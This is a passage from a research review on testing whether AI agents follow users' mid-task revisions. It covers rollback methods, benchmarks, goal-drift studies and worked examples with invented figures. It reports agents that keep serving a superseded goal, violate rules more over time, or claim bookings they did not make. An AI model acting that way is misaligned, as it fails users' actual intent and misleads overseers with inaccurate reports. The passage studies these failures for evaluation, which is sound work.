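The claim that this point is the only optimum also needs a stronger assumption. The proof requires going back further to have a strictly higher cost, but the stated assumptions imply only that the cost is no lower. If undoing and repeating the last kept action had zero cost, two rollback points would tie. Assuming that every discarded action wastes something is a simple way to repair the proof, and the algorithm picks a point with the lowest cost even without that assumption. Knowing about a tie would still be useful, because the agent could go back further and remove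 more outdated work at no extra cost.

### Rolling back compared with starting again

To test the algorithm, Zhai and colleagues built StreamBench, in which an agent uses simulated tools to plan an event, arrange a trip or publish a report. They compared seven ways of handling a revision, running DeepSeek-V3 144 times with each, for 1,008 runs in total. A separate copy of a DeepSeek model scored each outcome from 1 to 5 based on what the agent had actually sent, booked and paid for. The table shows the five main methods.

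| Response to the revision | Quality | Earlier actions discarded | Total actions | Tokens (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None needed (fresh run) | 3.79 | 0 | 18.0 | 77.1 |
| Undo everything and start again | 3.17 | 11.41 | 30.2 | 116.6 |
| Roll back to before the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 | 27.6 | 136.8 |
| Continue with the revision added | 2.78 | 0 | 28.2 | 137.0 |
| Ignore the revision | 1.99 | 0 | 22.9 | 110.0 |

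Rolling back worked about as well as starting again, which threw away 14.6 times as many actions. On a slightly larger set of runs, starting again scored 0.11 points higher on quality (95 percent interval -0.05 to 0.27). Rolling back beat simply continuing by 0.33 points (interval 0.13 to 0.52).

The ratio of 14.6 depends heavily on when the revision arrived. The user's message always came right after the agent's first compensable or irreversible action, and always contradicted it. Rolling back therefore discarded about one action, while restarting also discarded everything before it. In these runs, the algorithm had no chance to cancel a later booking that was still valid.

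The agent discarded fewer actions with this method, but it took only about 9 percent fewer actions in total than when it started again, and it used 17 percent more tokens.

Retractions, which Zhai and colleagues call cancellations, produced the largest gap from the fresh run. Agents scored 4.94 on average when they had the final request from the start, 3.46 when they started again after the retraction, and 2.94 when they rolled back. These scores are consistent with the kept work preserving the withdrawn requirement. However, each average covers only about 29 runs, and the agents that started again also did much worse than those in the fresh run.

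The results for different mixes of tools could have tested this more directly, because the algorithm never finds a conflict when all the tools are reversible. Agents with only reversible tools scored 3.70 with the algorithm and 3.93 when they started over. But these figures are unreliable. In the same table, agents that simply continued scored 2.78 with one mix of tools and higher with the other three, so their overall average must be higher than the reported 2.78.

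With other models, rolling back had a smaller advantage over continuing. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 2.07 when it rolled back and 1.88 when it continued. It did better when it started again, at 2.48, and scored 2.08 when it ignored the revision. Zhai and colleagues say their method needs an agent that can plan again after the rollback.

### Finding the part to discard

To keep the conference registration and discard the hotel note, an agent needs to know which parts of its earlier work are wrong. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) presents a method called LOCI for a related problem, in which an assistant misunderstands something the user said and the user rejects its proposal several turns later. The assistant can tell from the rejection that something is wrong, but not which turn caused it.

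LOCI treats the conversation as a series of constraints on what the user might want. For example, the user says "Not before 6 p.m." and the assistant wrongly records a departure before 6 p.m. After the rejection, LOCI estimates how likely each remaining option is to be the right one, and gives constraint $i$ the score

$$c_i = \sum_x b(x)\,[1 - \ell_i(x)]$$

where $b(x)$ is the estimated probability that the user wants option $x$, and $\ell_i(x)$ is 1 if the constraint allows that option and 0 if it excludes it. If evening flights have a combined probability of 0.7, the mistaken constraint gets a score of 0.7, because it excludes all of them.

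The assistant keeps a constraint with a low score, deletes one with a high score, and asks the user about any in between. In a guessing game played by Llama 3.1 8B, this policy needed 8.1 more turns on average to reach the right answer. Always asking took 12.0, always deleting the suspect constraint took 11.1, and starting again took 41.8. An assistant that starts again has to collect all the information a second time and may make the same mistake.

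Starting again caused much less extra work in dialogues about bookings, where the assistant could recover a lost requirement by asking one direct question. Restarting took 3.17 extra turns, compared with 2.63 for LOCI's mixed policy, and always deleting the suspect constraint did better still. Morosini and colleagues suggest that checking takes more effort than it saves when the user can easily repeat the information. By the same reasoning, an agent can more readily discard a search that takes two clicks to repeat than an hour of research.

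Recovery took longer when Llama 3.1 8B chose which constraints to check than when LOCI's scores were used, which reduced the number of extra turns by 41 percent. Morosini and colleagues suggest that whatever caused the model's original misunderstanding may also affect its diagnosis. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model, but the result is a reason to be cautious about asking an agent which of its own assumptions are out of date.

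LOCI assumes the user wants the same thing throughout, and Morosini and colleagues explicitly exclude users who revise their preferences. "Daytime" was correct when the flight agent recorded it. The method might still work after a revision if the scaffold scored old constraints against the options that fit the new request. The constraint ruling out the airline that only flies late would then score high, because it excludes many overnight flights. The hotel note would score zero because it excludes no flights, so the scaffold would have to compare whole trips to find it.

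## How can one test whether the revised course follows the new intent?

A single run rarely shows whether an agent has followed a revision. A wrong booking may be an ordinary mistake, and even a correct one may come from a search that the old request had narrowed. To tell these possibilities apart, a tester has to run each task several times and change one thing at a time. None of the benchmarks discussed so far includes all of the comparisons below, although researchers have tried most of them separately.

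### Tasks on which the old and new goals differ

The old and new goals must lead to different outcomes, and the grader must be able to recognize both. This is easy for the flight override, since a program can read the departure time on the booking. Retractions take more care, because the 9:15 is still acceptable to a user who no longer minds the time of day. The tester can fix this by having the user ask for the cheapest flight and making sure that flight leaves in the evening. InterruptBench's revisions and IntentFlux's decoys follow a similar rule, since each is supposed to affect the correct answer.

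The grader should then record whether the agent met the new goal, the old goal or neither. With a pass-or-fail grade, a booking for the 9:15 and a crashed browser would both be recorded simply as failures.

Some failures are unrelated to outdated information. *When Context Changes* (2026), a study of how models handle updates to the text they read, includes four GPT-5 answers that named the right venue but added a date or other wording that the grading program could not accept. In another case, a model's answer matched the best choice under earlier conditions, although the text it read contained no history of them. A few results will therefore match the old goal by chance, and the test has to count how many do so in runs where the agent never received that goal.

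The tester should also check that the new task is neither already complete nor impossible when the revision arrives. In *CALVIN-MAX*, Pakdamansavoji (2026) made a similar check for robot arms whose surroundings or instructions changed during a task. Moving a block can by itself complete or break a task, so Pakdamansavoji checked that the verdict stayed the same while the robot held still for 30 steps. For the flight agent, the tester would confirm that the half-finished form does not already satisfy the new request and that the site still offers an overnight flight.

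### Four runs of each task

Each task needs four runs with the same model, scaffold, tools and grader.

| Run | What the agent receives | What the comparison rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Revised | The old goal, then the revision partway through | This is the run under test |
| Fresh | The final goal from the start | The agent cannot do the final task anyway |
| No-update | The old goal and no revision | The agent would have met the final goal without the revision |
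| Length-matched | The final goal from the start, then neutral messages | The extra messages or the interruption caused the loss |

The revised and no-update runs are identical until the revision arrives, so the tester can record the opening part once and continue both runs from it. If the opening were run separately for each, a lucky search early in one run could look like an effect of the revision.

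Replaying the opening part of a run has to reproduce the same situation. Pakdamansavoji tested this by replaying runs without changing anything. Of 293 replays, 283 matched the original exactly and 290 had the same result on every instruction. Language-model agents will probably match less well once they continue on their own, because a model can respond differently to identical text. Each of the four runs therefore needs to be repeated several times.

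The limit on actions also affects the comparison, because an agent has fewer actions left after a revision than at the start of a fresh run, though its earlier work may still be useful. Pakdamansavoji found that a change in what a robot could see, such as a shifted camera, lowered performance by 5.4 points less when it came during a movement than when it was there from the beginning. A comparison of final scores combines the benefit of earlier progress with the disadvantage of having fewer actions left. To measure the effect of the limit, the tester can repeat the revised runs with a full new allowance of actions after the revision.

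### A worked example

Suppose researchers run 100 tasks once in each condition. All of these figures are invented.

| Run | New goal met | Old goal met | Neither met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 70 | 3 | 27 |
| Length-matched | 67 | 3 | 30 |
| Revised | 45 | 20 | 35 |
| No-update | 2 | 68 | 30 |

The agent meets the new goal in 25 fewer revised runs than fresh runs. It meets the old goal in 20 revised runs, compared with 3 fresh ones, which accounts for 17 of the 25. The other 8 are runs that met neither goal.

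The length-matched runs suggest that extra messages account for about 3 points of the loss. They don't lower the figure of 17 for old-goal outcomes, because those outcomes are as rare in the length-matched runs as in the fresh runs. The no-update runs met the new goal only twice, so nearly all of the 45 successes in the revised runs must have depended on the user's update.

These estimates are imprecise because each task was run only once. If the runs are independent, the 95 percent intervals extend about 9 points either side of 17 and about 13 points either side of 25.

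The 17 points may still understate anchoring, because an agent can keep working toward the old goal and fail to reach it. If it searches for the 9:15 but presses the wrong button and books nothing, the grader records "neither".

The no-update runs help show how large this omission could be. Without the revision, the agent reached the old goal in only 68 of 100 tasks. Suppose that some revised runs ignored the revision completely and the rest went the way the length-matched runs did. About 26 runs would have to ignore the revision to produce 20 old-goal outcomes, since 68 percent of 26 is about 18 and 3 percent of the remaining 74 is about 2. Real runs won't divide so neatly into two groups, so 26 is only an illustration.

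Anchoring can also affect runs that pass. The agent might book an overnight flight for $380 instead of a $310 seat on the airline that flies late, because its notes still rule out that airline. The booking is under $400 and counts among the 45 successes, but the old request made it $70 more expensive.

### When to send the revision

The revision can arrive after a fixed share of the agent's original run, usually 60 percent in InterruptBench, or at a milestone, as in DynaRev. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues checked how far the two methods would differ. For the first revision in a subset of their tasks, they calculated

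$$r = \min\left(\frac{t}{L},\ 1\right)$$

where $t$ is the step at which the milestone triggered the revision and $L$ is the number of steps the same agent took when it carried out only the opening request.

On average, agents reached the milestone 56.8 percent of the way through a run, close to InterruptBench's 60 percent. But the standard deviation was 28.5 points, so they often reached it much earlier or later. Agents also differed on the same task. The median gap between the earliest and latest positions was 36.4 points, and the gap exceeded 40 points on 46.7 percent of tasks.

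A revision sent at a fixed 60 percent would therefore reach agents at different stages of the task. An agent that is further along has more old work to correct, so it could do worse even if it handles revisions equally well. Some of the measured spread may be ordinary variation, since $t$ and $L$ come from separate runs and an agent's step count varies between runs.

Milestones matter most when comparing different agents. When one agent's revised and no-update runs continue from the same recorded opening, the two runs are identical up to the point where the revision arrives.

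A milestone should also come late enough that the agent has already produced some work for the old request. If the user switches to an overnight flight before the agent has searched, the test mostly measures whether the agent reads the new message. Once the agent has written a shortlist and started the form, a switch also requires it to work out what to change. The tester should fix the milestone before seeing any results, as Pakdamansavoji did with the robots, so that the choice can't favour runs that went well or badly.

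### An apt first response is weak evidence

An observer might be reassured if an agent starts searching for overnight flights right after the user asks for one. In DynaRev, a model judges this immediate response from the agent's next few actions. The table gives the full results.

| Model | Apt first responses (%) | Requirements met after an apt response (%) | Requirements met otherwise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
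| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 66.8 | 68.3 | 64.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 68.8 | 58.7 | 46.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 69.4 | 72.0 | 69.6 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 68.4 | 60.9 | 57.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 68.3 | 67.7 | 62.8 |

The last two columns cover the requirements that the revision introduced or changed. All five models met more of these after an apt first response, so the measure has some value. Even then, they left 28 to 41 percent unmet. The models also differed by only 2.6 points at most in the first column, although the share of tasks they completed varied by about 15 points.

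An agent can adjust to a revision and later break the revised requirement, as happened in one failed run that Zhang, Zhou and colleagues describe. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) similarly reports that coding agents under pressure to break a rule tended to violate it more often over time, and it warns against relying on early checks of compliance.

Changing an agent's next step can also have little effect on the final result. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) studied models that revise a text after feedback, for instance to reach an exact length, and that had started looping back to earlier drafts. The researchers deleted the old drafts and feedback and let the models continue from the same point. The next step then broke the loop more often, by 42.2 percentage points for a Llama model and 49.2 for a GLM model, but the final success rate rose by only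 10.8 and 5.0 points, respectively.

A test should record separately whether the instructions changed, whether the agent then behaved differently, and whether it finally succeeded. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) separates these stages. Giving a simulated supervisor a fact that a coding agent had left out of its report changed the supervisor's instructions 18.9 points more often than reminding it of a known fact did. But the agents behaved differently in only a small share of the paired runs. Many had already solved the task by that point, which left little room for improvement.

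AgentChangeBench similarly divides recovery time into stages. Only the last stage, achieving the new goal, requires a finished result, and even an agent that reaches it may leave old work in place.

### Checking what the agent left behind

To find leftovers, the tester can save a copy of the world state and the agent's notes when the revision arrives, then list which requirements each item depends on. After the run, the tester compares each item with what should have happened. For the overnight flight, the list might look like this:

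| Item when the revision arrives | Depends on | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Filter for morning departures | "daytime" | The agent removes or changes it |
| 9:15 flight on the form | "daytime" | The agent replaces it |
| Passenger's name | No superseded requirement | The agent keeps it |
| Hotel reservation for the night of the 12th | "12 May" and "daytime" | The agent cancels it, or tells the user if it can't |
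| Note ruling out the late-flying airline | "daytime" | The agent considers the airline again |

A program can check the first four items in the browser or the booking records. The note may leave no visible trace, so the tester should set up the task to reveal its effect. For example, if the late-flying airline has the cheapest suitable flight and the user asks for the cheapest, an agent that still excludes the airline will book the wrong flight.

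Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, measured the holdings left over from an earlier goal in a simulated investment fund. In one test, the agent's overall goal was to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio, but it was instructed to pursue profit first and switch once the fund reached $5 billion. By then, more than 95 percent of its holdings were in stocks that suited the profit goal, and it had been instructed to sell those with comparatively high emissions after the switch.

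The researchers scored new purchases separately from old holdings. Their score for holdings, which they call drift through inaction, is

$$GD_{\text{inaction}} = \max(0,\ \psi_e - \psi_b)$$

where $\psi_e$ is the share of the final portfolio that still suits the profit goal, and $\psi_b$ is the same share in a baseline run where the agent had the emissions goal from the start and owned nothing. If these shares were 40 and 5 percent, the score would be 0.35.

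Agents consistently drifted more through inaction than through new purchases. Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost entirely the right stocks after the switch, but its drift score for old holdings rose as the profit phase got longer. A test of its new actions alone would have missed most of the problem. These 2024 models were told from the start that the goal would change, so their results are weak evidence of how often current agents leave old work in place after a surprise revision.

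*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in newer models. In one test, the models took over a simulation from GPT-4o mini, which had spent 32 steps minimizing emissions and another ten after the goal changed to profit. Most identified the profit goal and spent new money on profitable stocks, but kept the environmental stocks they had inherited. Only GPT-5.1 consistently reached a drift score of zero within ten steps.

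Some of this may come from unclear instructions. In a related test, GPT-5-mini had trouble following the goal fully until the instructions stated that the available budget included stocks the fund already held. The tester therefore has to make sure the revised request clearly covers anything left over from the earlier task. Otherwise, an agent that keeps a hotel booking because the user might still want it has not necessarily anchored.

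Correcting a fact in the agent's text can leave conclusions based on the old fact in place. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) edited a model's written reasoning about which files were locked. After one edit, Qwen3.5-9B's reasoning listed alpha.log as unlocked but still contained the conclusion that report.txt was the only unlocked file. The agent then locked report.txt instead of moving alpha.log. Across the examples where the file was originally locked, editing the lock status raised the log-probability of the move command about a quarter as much as replacing all the reasoning did. The conclusions left in the text probably explain part of the difference, though the paper measured the two effects against different baselines.

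### Varying only the discarded request

The leftover check depends on someone guessing where the old request might have had an effect. A stronger test is to keep the final goal fixed, vary only the request that the user discards, and see whether the outcome changes. This design is inferred from the weaknesses of existing tests, and no published experiment appears to have carried it out in full on agents that use tools.

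For the flight task, the user could start by asking for a morning flight, an afternoon flight, or a flight with no stated time. All three versions have the same other requirements, and at the same milestone in each, the user sends the same message: "It has to be an overnight flight." If the discarded request no longer affects the agent's choice, the agent should book any given flight about as often in one version as in the others.

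The outcomes will differ somewhat by chance, so the test needs repeated runs of each version. Let $Y_a$ and $Y_a'$ be the outcomes of two runs in which the user discarded request $a$, and let $Y_b$ and $Y_b'$ be the same for request $b$. The influence of the discarded request is then

$$\text{influence} = P(Y_a \neq Y_b) - \frac{P(Y_a \neq Y_a') + P(Y_b \neq Y_b')}{2}$$

The measure is how often outcomes differ between the two versions, minus how often they differ between runs of the same version. It is zero if each outcome has the same probability under both versions, and positive otherwise.

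Suppose an agent can book one of two overnight flights, one for $310 with the late-flying airline and one for $340. In invented results, it books the cheaper flight in 50 percent of runs when the user says "morning" and later discards it, and in 90 percent when the user never states a time. If we compare one run from each version, the bookings differ 50 percent of the time. If we compare two runs of the same version, they differ 50 percent of the time in the "morning" version and 18 percent in the other, an average of 34 percent. The influence of "morning" is the difference, 0.50 − 0.34 = 0.16.

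Both flights satisfy the final request, so the four-run test would record no failures. But varying the discarded request would show that "morning" affected the choice.

The design also controls for where the new requirement appears in the conversation. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) reports that two models did worse when an ambiguous request came before its clarification than after it, although the final information was equivalent. According to the paper, this difference could partly reflect the extra weight models give to recent text. In the flight test, the word "overnight" appears at the same milestone in every version, so its position is unlikely to explain a difference between versions.

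Intent-Eval's rejected proposals partly provide this test, since the user mentions something and then discards it, leaving the correct answer unchanged. Chen and colleagues also added up to four different rejected proposals about one requirement. Accuracy tended to fall as they added more, but it also tended to fall with repeated clarifications, so the discarded content may not have been the only cause. InterruptBench gives each task three opening requests with the same final goal, but these need different types of revision, and the published comparison covers only success and cost.

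### Separating unavoidable costs from anchoring

A difference between versions isn't always the agent's fault, because it may come from an earlier action the agent can't reverse, such as buying a non-refundable seat. The easiest way to rule this out is to send the revision before the agent does anything it can't undo.

If the test has to include such actions, the tester can give the same browser and the final request to a new agent that has not seen the conversation. If the new agent does equally badly, the world state is probably responsible. If it does better, something in the first agent's text probably hurt its performance. The comparison is imperfect because the new agent also lacks useful facts, such as prices the first agent had found, which could hide a benefit from removing the old text.

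Pakdamansavoji's work shows that these effects are hard to separate cleanly. To find out why some changes did less harm when made during a movement, Pakdamansavoji returned the robot's arm and memory to the start of the instruction but left the surroundings changed. This removed the benefit of earlier progress for all ten control policies. But only three policies performed the same after rewinding as they did when the change was in place from the start. Based on an exploratory check, Pakdamansavoji attributed most of the remaining gap to the steps lost in rewinding.

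The discarded request can also be legitimate evidence about the user. Someone who first asked for a morning flight may dislike arriving in the middle of the night, so an agent might reasonably choose an overnight flight that lands at 7 a.m. over one that lands at 4 a.m. The tester should choose discarded requests that reveal as little as possible about what the user would want under the new goal, or state the relevant preference in every version.

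### Invariance and sensitivity

*One Word, Different Action* (Liu, Yang and Lei, 2026) uses two related measures for robots, changing the wording of an instruction while keeping the physical situation and available actions fixed. "Decision invariance" is the share of instruction pairs with the same task but different wording for which the model makes the same correct decision both times. "Decision sensitivity" is the share of pairs with different tasks for which the model makes the correct decision for each version.

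Varying the discarded request tests invariance, because the earlier text changes but the right outcome does not. Comparing the revised and no-update runs tests sensitivity, because the agent should act differently when the user changes the goal. A useful agent needs to pass both, because an agent could avoid being influenced by rejected proposals by ignoring every message after the first, or respond to all the real revisions by changing course after every message.

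The four language models in the robot benchmark scored higher on invariance than on sensitivity:

| Model | Invariance | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5-FP8 | 0.961 | 0.843 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.657 | 0.471 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.755 | 0.696 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.814 | 0.667 |

This gap is not evidence of anchoring, because the benchmark tests separate decisions and never has the user revise a task while the robot is carrying it out. The gap could also arise because a model must solve two different tasks to show sensitivity but only one task in two wordings to show invariance, and a model that can solve one wording can often solve the other. The tests used text descriptions of situations that the researchers had collected with a real robot, and three of the four models are small.

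### Comparing stated goals with actions

Asking an agent what it is trying to do can help explain a failure. Arike and colleagues ended their simulations with the message "Please state the goal that you are generally following." Another model then classified each stated goal as the assigned goal, the competing goal or a mixture.

The goals the agents stated mostly matched their actions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which drifted least, never stated a drifted goal in 240 runs. But after long profit phases without outside pressure, GPT-4o drifted more than Claude 3.5 Haiku yet stated a drifted goal less often.

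The newer models that Menon and colleagues tested consistently identified the new goal, but Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 often failed to follow it fully. Testing whether a model follows the new goal therefore requires checking the portfolio or booking itself, even when the model states the goal correctly.

An agent's statements about its goal are more useful for finding the cause of a failure. Menon and colleagues also changed the goal by rewriting the agent's original instructions without announcing it. Qwen3-235B and the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently kept to the old goal. The researchers could not tell whether these models had missed the change or noticed it and decided to continue. If an agent states the old goal, it has probably missed or rejected the revision. If it states the new goal and still books the 9:15, the problem is more likely in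 how it turns the goal into actions.

The tester should ask this question after the run or in a separate copy of it. Asking during the run could prompt the agent to reread the revision, and the answer would stay in its context as a reminder.

### Simulated users and judges that hide the problem

A simulated user can give the same kind of reminder by accident. In the live tool-use test for IntentFlux, revisions appeared harmless when the simulated user restated the final goal near the end of the conversation, as the original procedure required. When Zhang, Cao and colleagues removed the restatement, the average score with revisions was 0.103 below the score with a fixed goal (95 percent interval 0.026 to 0.180).

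Even a simulated user that mostly follows its plan may restate requirements unnecessarily, which tends to make anchoring look rarer than it is. Zhang, Cao and colleagues checked 100 of the messages that their simulated user wrote for planned changes to the goal, and judged 96 percent faithful to the plan. Most of the remaining errors were unnecessary restatements. The tester should search the dialogues for restatements and either remove them or report those runs separately. The search should include the simulated user's answers to the agent's questions, because an answer such as "Yes, overnight, as I said" restates the goal.

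Model judges can also make mistakes, and Zhang, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the judgments in DynaRev are imperfect. A judge that relies on an agent's closing message may accept "I've booked your overnight flight" when the agent booked the 9:15. If the judge in the invented example made this mistake in 5 of the 20 revised runs that ended with the old goal, it would count 50 runs as meeting the new goal instead of 45, and the measured rise in old-goal outcomes would be 12 points instead of 17.

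Programs should grade bookings, files and form fields wherever they can. If a model has to judge the rest, it should receive the final goal and the evidence but not the earlier requests, since it might also confuse old and new requirements. People should check a sample of its judgments from every kind of run. Overall agreement is not enough, because a judge could be right 95 percent of the time and still make most of its mistakes on outcomes that match the old goal, which are the ones the test needs to count.

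### Scoring requirements that the agent wrongly drops

An agent could do well on most of these checks and still book the $620 overnight ticket, by following the newest message and neglecting everything else. The test needs a matching score for requirements that were in force both before and after the revision. If $K$ is the share of these continuing requirements that the agent meets, the score is

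$$\text{wrongly dropped} = K_{\text{fresh}} - K_{\text{revised}}$$

Suppose each of the 100 invented tasks has three continuing requirements, such as the route, the date and the price limit. If the agent meets 276 of the 300 requirements (92%) in the fresh runs and 249 (83%) in the revised runs, the score is 9 percentage points. The same calculation with the length-matched runs shows how much of this is ordinary forgetting in a longer conversation. Runs in which the agent books nothing need to be counted separately, because a missing booking does not show which requirement the agent dropped.

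Some tasks should also include messages that don't call for a change. A user might suggest flying on the 13th and then decide against it, or remark that overnight flights are unpleasant without asking for anything. An agent that changes the booking in either case is making the opposite mistake to anchoring.

The two scores should stay separate, because agents with the same pass rate can need different remedies. A reminder that "daytime" no longer applies might help an agent that often books the 9:15, but an agent that often exceeds the price limit needs a reminder that the limit still applies.
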